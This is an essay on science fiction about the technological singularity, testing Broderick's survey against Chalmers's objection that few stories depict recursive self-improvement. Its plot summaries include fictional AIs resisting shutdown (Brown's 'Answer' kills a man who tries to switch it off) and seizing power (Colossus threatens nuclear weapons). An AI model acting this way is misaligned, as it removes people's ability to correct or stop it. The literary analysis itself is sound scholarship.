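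In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, one of Vinge's "Powers", the superhuman minds of the outermost zone, acts and speaks through a human character. According to another entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the character has to lose this direct connection before he can become a believable player in the story. Even then he carries fragments of the Power's plan and acts on them without fully understanding why. Vinge can therefore show a superhuman purpose through its effects on someone the reader knows, without having to write out the reasoning behind it.

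Vinge had tried something similar in his novella "True Names" (1981), in which two hackers take control of most of the world's computing power while fighting a hidden enemy. They briefly become far more than human, then give up their power. Vinge describes that power mostly through what they can perceive and control, such as the traffic on every network at once. This makes them seem enormous, but in his later terms they are closer to "weakly" superhuman, with more speed and reach than other people.

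Iain M. Banks removed godlike beings from the plots of his Culture novels by having old civilisations eventually "Sublime", or leave the material world for an existence that the living cannot observe. In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky*, the AI that scattered humanity tells people that it is not their god, then forbids them to interfere with its past by travelling in time, and enforces the ban by destroying whole civilisations. The message doesn't reveal what else the AI thinks about, but the plot only needs a law that human characters can obey or break.

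Portraying a superintelligence as a god is risky because the gods of most religions care what people do. Readers bring that expectation to the story, and a writer who wants to suggest a mind indifferent to people has to work against it. Wonders are also harder to write than they used to be. Vinge mentions comic-book writers who worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

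An older kind of story makes the superior mind a lonely individual. In J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), a superintelligent child grows up among people who seem subnormal to him. Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is a colder version of the same idea, but it adds an observer who cannot keep up with the superior mind. He is the narrator, an ordinary journalist whom John treats as a loyal dog and calls Fido. Vinge's first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), also has a heroine whose unprecedented intelligence makes her a misfit, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* notes. These books are good on contempt and isolation, which people of any intelligence can feel, but they don't need a singularity because they leave the rest of the world much as it was.

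### Broderick's *Transcension*

Broderick had faced these choices as a novelist a decade before the journal paper. His *Transcension* (2002), which won Australia's Aurealis Award, according to Locus, takes place in a comfortable future governed by Aleph, an artificial mind. He surrounds Aleph with people a reader can follow. Amanda is a gifted, bored young woman in a society that withholds adult status until age 30. Mathewmark is a teenager from a religious valley whose people have given up advanced technology. The magistrate who repeatedly deals with Amanda's offences died early in the twenty-first century, and doctors later thawed and revived him.

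All three are versions of the observer left behind. Mathewmark knows less about his world than the reader does, and the magistrate comes from roughly the reader's time, so other characters have reason to explain things to both of them. The magistrate is also more closely connected to Aleph, which grew from a copy of his mind, though he can't tell from this what Aleph is thinking now. The connection gives Broderick a human starting point for the machine, much as Manfred does for Stross.

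## Chalmers's reply: how many of these stories contain an intelligence explosion?

In his 2012 reply to the symposium's 26 contributions, Chalmers began by counting opinions. About four contributors wholeheartedly thought a singularity was likely: Hutter, Kurzweil, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Frank Tipler. Another eleven or so, including Broderick, leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected the idea outright. Chalmers did not place the remaining contributor, the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness.

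Being in the sympathetic group doesn't tell us whether Broderick expected a singularity, since "Terrible Angels" only supposes that one is coming.

Tipler went furthest, arguing that the laws of nature make a singularity inevitable. In Awret's summary of the argument, entropy in a contracting universe cannot grow forever, and only an intelligence explosion can supply the cooling this requires. The argument assumes that the universe will eventually contract, which most cosmologists doubt.

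Hanson, one of the mild sceptics, complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because ordinary progress would produce superintelligence anyway. He pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, and to cultural development. Chalmers answered that 300 years of the Flynn effect would add 90 points. That might take people past today's most intelligent human, but not by anything like the gap between a human and a mouse. He thought economic and cultural growth might do more, but saw little reason to expect it to produce a gap that large within centuries.

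Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and one of the outright sceptics, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes what no ordinary computer can, so AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, which leaves plenty of room for greater intelligence within that class. Only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with his arguments in this much detail.

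Broderick's paper stands apart from these disputes. Chalmers also sorted the contributions by subject, and put twelve under the question of whether a singularity, or AI itself, will happen. He listed only two, Broderick's on science fiction and the philosopher Eric Steinhart's on theology, as linking the singularity to another field. Awret left Broderick out when he matched commentaries to the steps of Chalmers's argument. This is reasonable, since a survey of stories neither supports nor refutes a premise about what machines can do.

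### The objection

Chalmers replied to Broderick and Steinhart together in a single paragraph. He called the connections they drew fascinating and agreed that others had put forward many of the key ideas long ago. But he observed that very few of the works Broderick discusses focus on a singularity in the sense of a recursive intelligence explosion. "The Last Evolution" perhaps comes closest. Some of Vinge's works have an element of recursion, though less than one might expect. Most of the others "focus simply on greater-than-human intelligence", which Chalmers considered important but less than a full singularity.

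He had already singled out Campbell's story in a footnote to his 2010 article, so Broderick's survey had not given him a better example.

Chalmers offers no count and names no title by Vinge. He also writes of what the stories focus on, and a story can have an intelligence explosion in its background without focusing on it. Breaking recursion into three conditions makes his claim easier to check:

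1. The story has minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds design successors.
3. The successors design still better ones, and the process repeats.

In his answer to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, Chalmers points out that his argument requires each generation to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. Without that minimum, machines could keep improving and never produce an explosion. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the first machine scores 110 and later generations add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Each machine scores higher than the one that designed it, but none ever reaches 130. If every gain is at least 10, the eleventh machine scores at least 210, and the scores grow without limit. A story cannot narrate an endless series, so it seems fair to require at least two rounds of machines designing better machines, with some sign that the rounds could continue.

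### "The Last Evolution"

Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) is set in 2538, when machines have learned to think independently and humanity has shrunk from nearly ten billion people to two million. The machines reason slowly and never make mistakes, while people leap to conclusions without knowing how they got there. Roal, one of the two greatest human scientists, tells the machines that they are already far more intelligent than people, so the first condition seems to hold from the start.

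Aliens called the Outsiders then attack with a hundred ships, and nearly ten thousand more are on the way. Most of the machines help build F-1, a new kind of brain that combines all the scientific knowledge of people and machines. F-1 builds F-2, which has unlimited memory and can release energy by annihilating matter. F-1 burns out its generators in the process, and F-2 judges its own type better and takes F-1 apart instead of repairing it.

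Later F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to create beings of pure force. The first attacks F-2, which destroys it with a beam from the plant. The second sends the Outsiders home.

Each of these machines is more capable than its maker, and there are three such steps in a row, so Campbell's story meets the second condition and much of the third. But both decisive ideas come from Roal. F-1 discovers the new source of energy by following Roal's daydream about why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the proton. F-2 sets out to make a being of force because Roal has just imagined one, and it tells him that human brains have leapt ahead of the machines.

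A machine that needs this help isn't ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because a person still surpasses it at one intellectual activity. Good's recursion starts when machines no longer need a human designer. In Campbell's story, this happens with the being of force at the earliest, and the series stops there. The being doubles in size by itself, but that isn't the same as designing a successor. F-2, who turns out to be the narrator, reports 125,000 years later that there are countless millions of these beings and mentions nothing better, so Campbell seems to have meant the "last" in his title literally.

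The steps don't get faster either. F-1 takes a day to build, F-2 apparently takes minutes, and the being of force and its power plant take about another day.

Chalmers's summary makes the story sound better for humans than it is. In his version, humans defend themselves by designing systems that design ever smarter ones, and finally win the war. In Campbell's story, machines build F-1, and by the time the being of force appears, Roal and his colleague Trest are the only people left alive. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such ideas, calls Campbell's machines "self-reproducing and self-designing". It finds the story more optimistic than S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), in which machines also replace humanity, though that optimism must mostly concern the machines' future.

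### Three other stories

In *Accelerando*, one of Broderick's examples, Stross's Vile Offspring easily meet the first condition. The other two are harder to judge because Stross mainly describes these minds spreading. HiLobrow describes the AIs around the distant star as turning spare matter into more copies of themselves. Copying a machine lets more work get done, but it doesn't produce a more intelligent machine. Someone or something presumably designed better minds along the way, but Stross doesn't show most of that work.

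*Marooned in Realtime*, apparently another of Broderick's examples, shows technology accelerating and minds nearly merging, but skips whatever came next. The reader therefore can't tell whether a complete intelligence explosion took place.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists Greg Bear's *Blood Music* among the fiction Vinge cites in his 1993 essay. In EBSCO's summary, *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, a researcher injects himself with his engineered cells after his employer fires him, and the cells become conscious and begin to communicate. According to Hachette's *Blood Music* (2015), they "learn and grow" as they transform his body.

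Bear's cells are closer to recursion than machines that only copy themselves, because they become more capable as they spread. They meet the second condition only if a mind that rebuilds itself counts as designing a successor. A generous reader could say it does, but a mind can learn more without getting better at designing minds, and a mind that only learns may level off.

| Story | Whose example | Minds above human level? | Do they design successors? | Do successors design better ones? |
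|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Evolution" | Chalmers and Broderick | Yes, although people keep one advantage until late | Yes | Yes, for a few steps |
| *Accelerando* | Broderick | Yes | Implied | Implied |
| *Marooned in Realtime* | Broderick, apparently | Nearly, then offstage | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Blood Music* | Vinge | Yes | Arguably, by rebuilding themselves | Unclear |

These four stories fit Chalmers's description well, though they are too few to show what is true of the whole survey. Vinge's case is the most surprising, because he was better placed than any other novelist to write about recursion. In his essay, Vinge says Good "captured the essence of the runaway". He probably kept the runaway offstage in his fiction because he thought nobody could describe the result.

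Campbell avoided this problem by telling the story from outside, as a series of machines each building a better one, so he never had to invent a superhuman thought. But he then struggled to find something for the people to do. Roal and Trest spend much of the war watching screens, and Roal matters to the plot only because the machines need his hunches. A novelist writing several hundred pages has good reason to leave the recursion in the background, even if they could describe it.

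### Does Broderick need recursion?

Broderick does not seem to have answered Chalmers in print. His best defence would be that the objection depends on Good's definition of a singularity, which Broderick never adopted.

His earlier remarks provide some evidence for this. On a mailing list in 2001, another contributor complained that newer uses of "singularity" did not fit Vinge's and that there might be no going back. Broderick replied in mock despair and quoted Vinge's forecast that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the human era would end shortly afterwards. In 2004 he commented on a blog post titled *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. He considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall", objected that neither conveyed the acceleration of change, and proposed "the Spike".

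If a singularity story needs only superhuman minds, acceleration and opacity, *Accelerando* and *Marooned in Realtime* clearly belong in the survey. Chalmers's remark that most of the other works are about greater-than-human intelligence is also then a much weaker objection to including them, as long as those minds transform the world.

Broderick would have found some support in the symposium for a broader idea of the singularity than an intelligence explosion. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines the singularity as self-accelerating technology that produces infinite progress in finite time, and treats an intelligence explosion as one popular way it might happen. Even Chalmers recalls that he was first fascinated by the idea that all of human history might converge to a single point. He had thought this was crucial to the singularity, and was a little disappointed that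 later discussions had lost sight of it.

The defence is weaker where it relies on Vinge. He didn't require a story to show recursion, but he thought it caused the runaway change. In *The Spike*, Broderick also expected development to speed up further once AI took part in it. Chalmers is right that the fiction mostly leaves out a process that Vinge and Broderick both thought important. That would be a serious gap in a history of Good's idea, but it matters much less in a survey of how writers have imagined living through the change.

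### What such a catalogue is good for

Beyond the symposium, the paper seems to have attracted little discussion. One reader commented online that most of it consists of summaries. Summaries are useful for finding out who wrote about an idea first, which is how Awret used the paper, but they are less useful for applying the recursion test, because the result can depend on a detail such as whether Roal or F-1 had the crucial thought.

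A broad catalogue is better than a narrow one for studying how people might react to a superior power. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine says there is, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who tries to switch it off. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), American and Soviet defence computers join together and take over the world by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Colossus tells its designer that people will come to love it. Neither plot depends on machines designing ever better machines, so a survey limited to stories that do could miss both.

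Readers of a broad catalogue may treat everything in it as one theory. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) credits some science fiction with improving people's understanding of AI and its risks, but objects to critics who attack film plots as if they were scientific hypotheses. In the popular version, hostile robots rise against humanity, whereas more careful writers on AI risk emphasise machines that are indifferent to people. Sorting stories by mechanism would help critics see which ones resemble Good's argument and which only feature robots.

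In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) makes a harsher criticism, arguing that science fiction feeds unfounded speculation about AI. Grba accepts that stories can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but not valid forecasts, because they are dramas written for popular consumption. Grba adds that stories can give certain ideas standing among scientists and engineers regardless of whether the ideas are sound.

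Grba doesn't discuss Broderick, but the point about forecasts applies to anyone who reads the survey as evidence that a singularity is coming. Broderick's idea of the megatext strengthens that point, because if writers take their devices from a common pool, their stories about runaway machines aren't independent judgements that machines will run away.

The claim about influence fits the intelligence explosion less well. If very few stories contain recursion, fiction was probably not the main way the idea reached researchers. Chalmers remembers feeling, as a graduate student in the early 1990s, that he had thought of it himself, but he suspects it came partly from *Mind Children* (1988), a nonfiction book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He did pick up a novelist's sense of the word "singularity" in 1997, from the website of the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.
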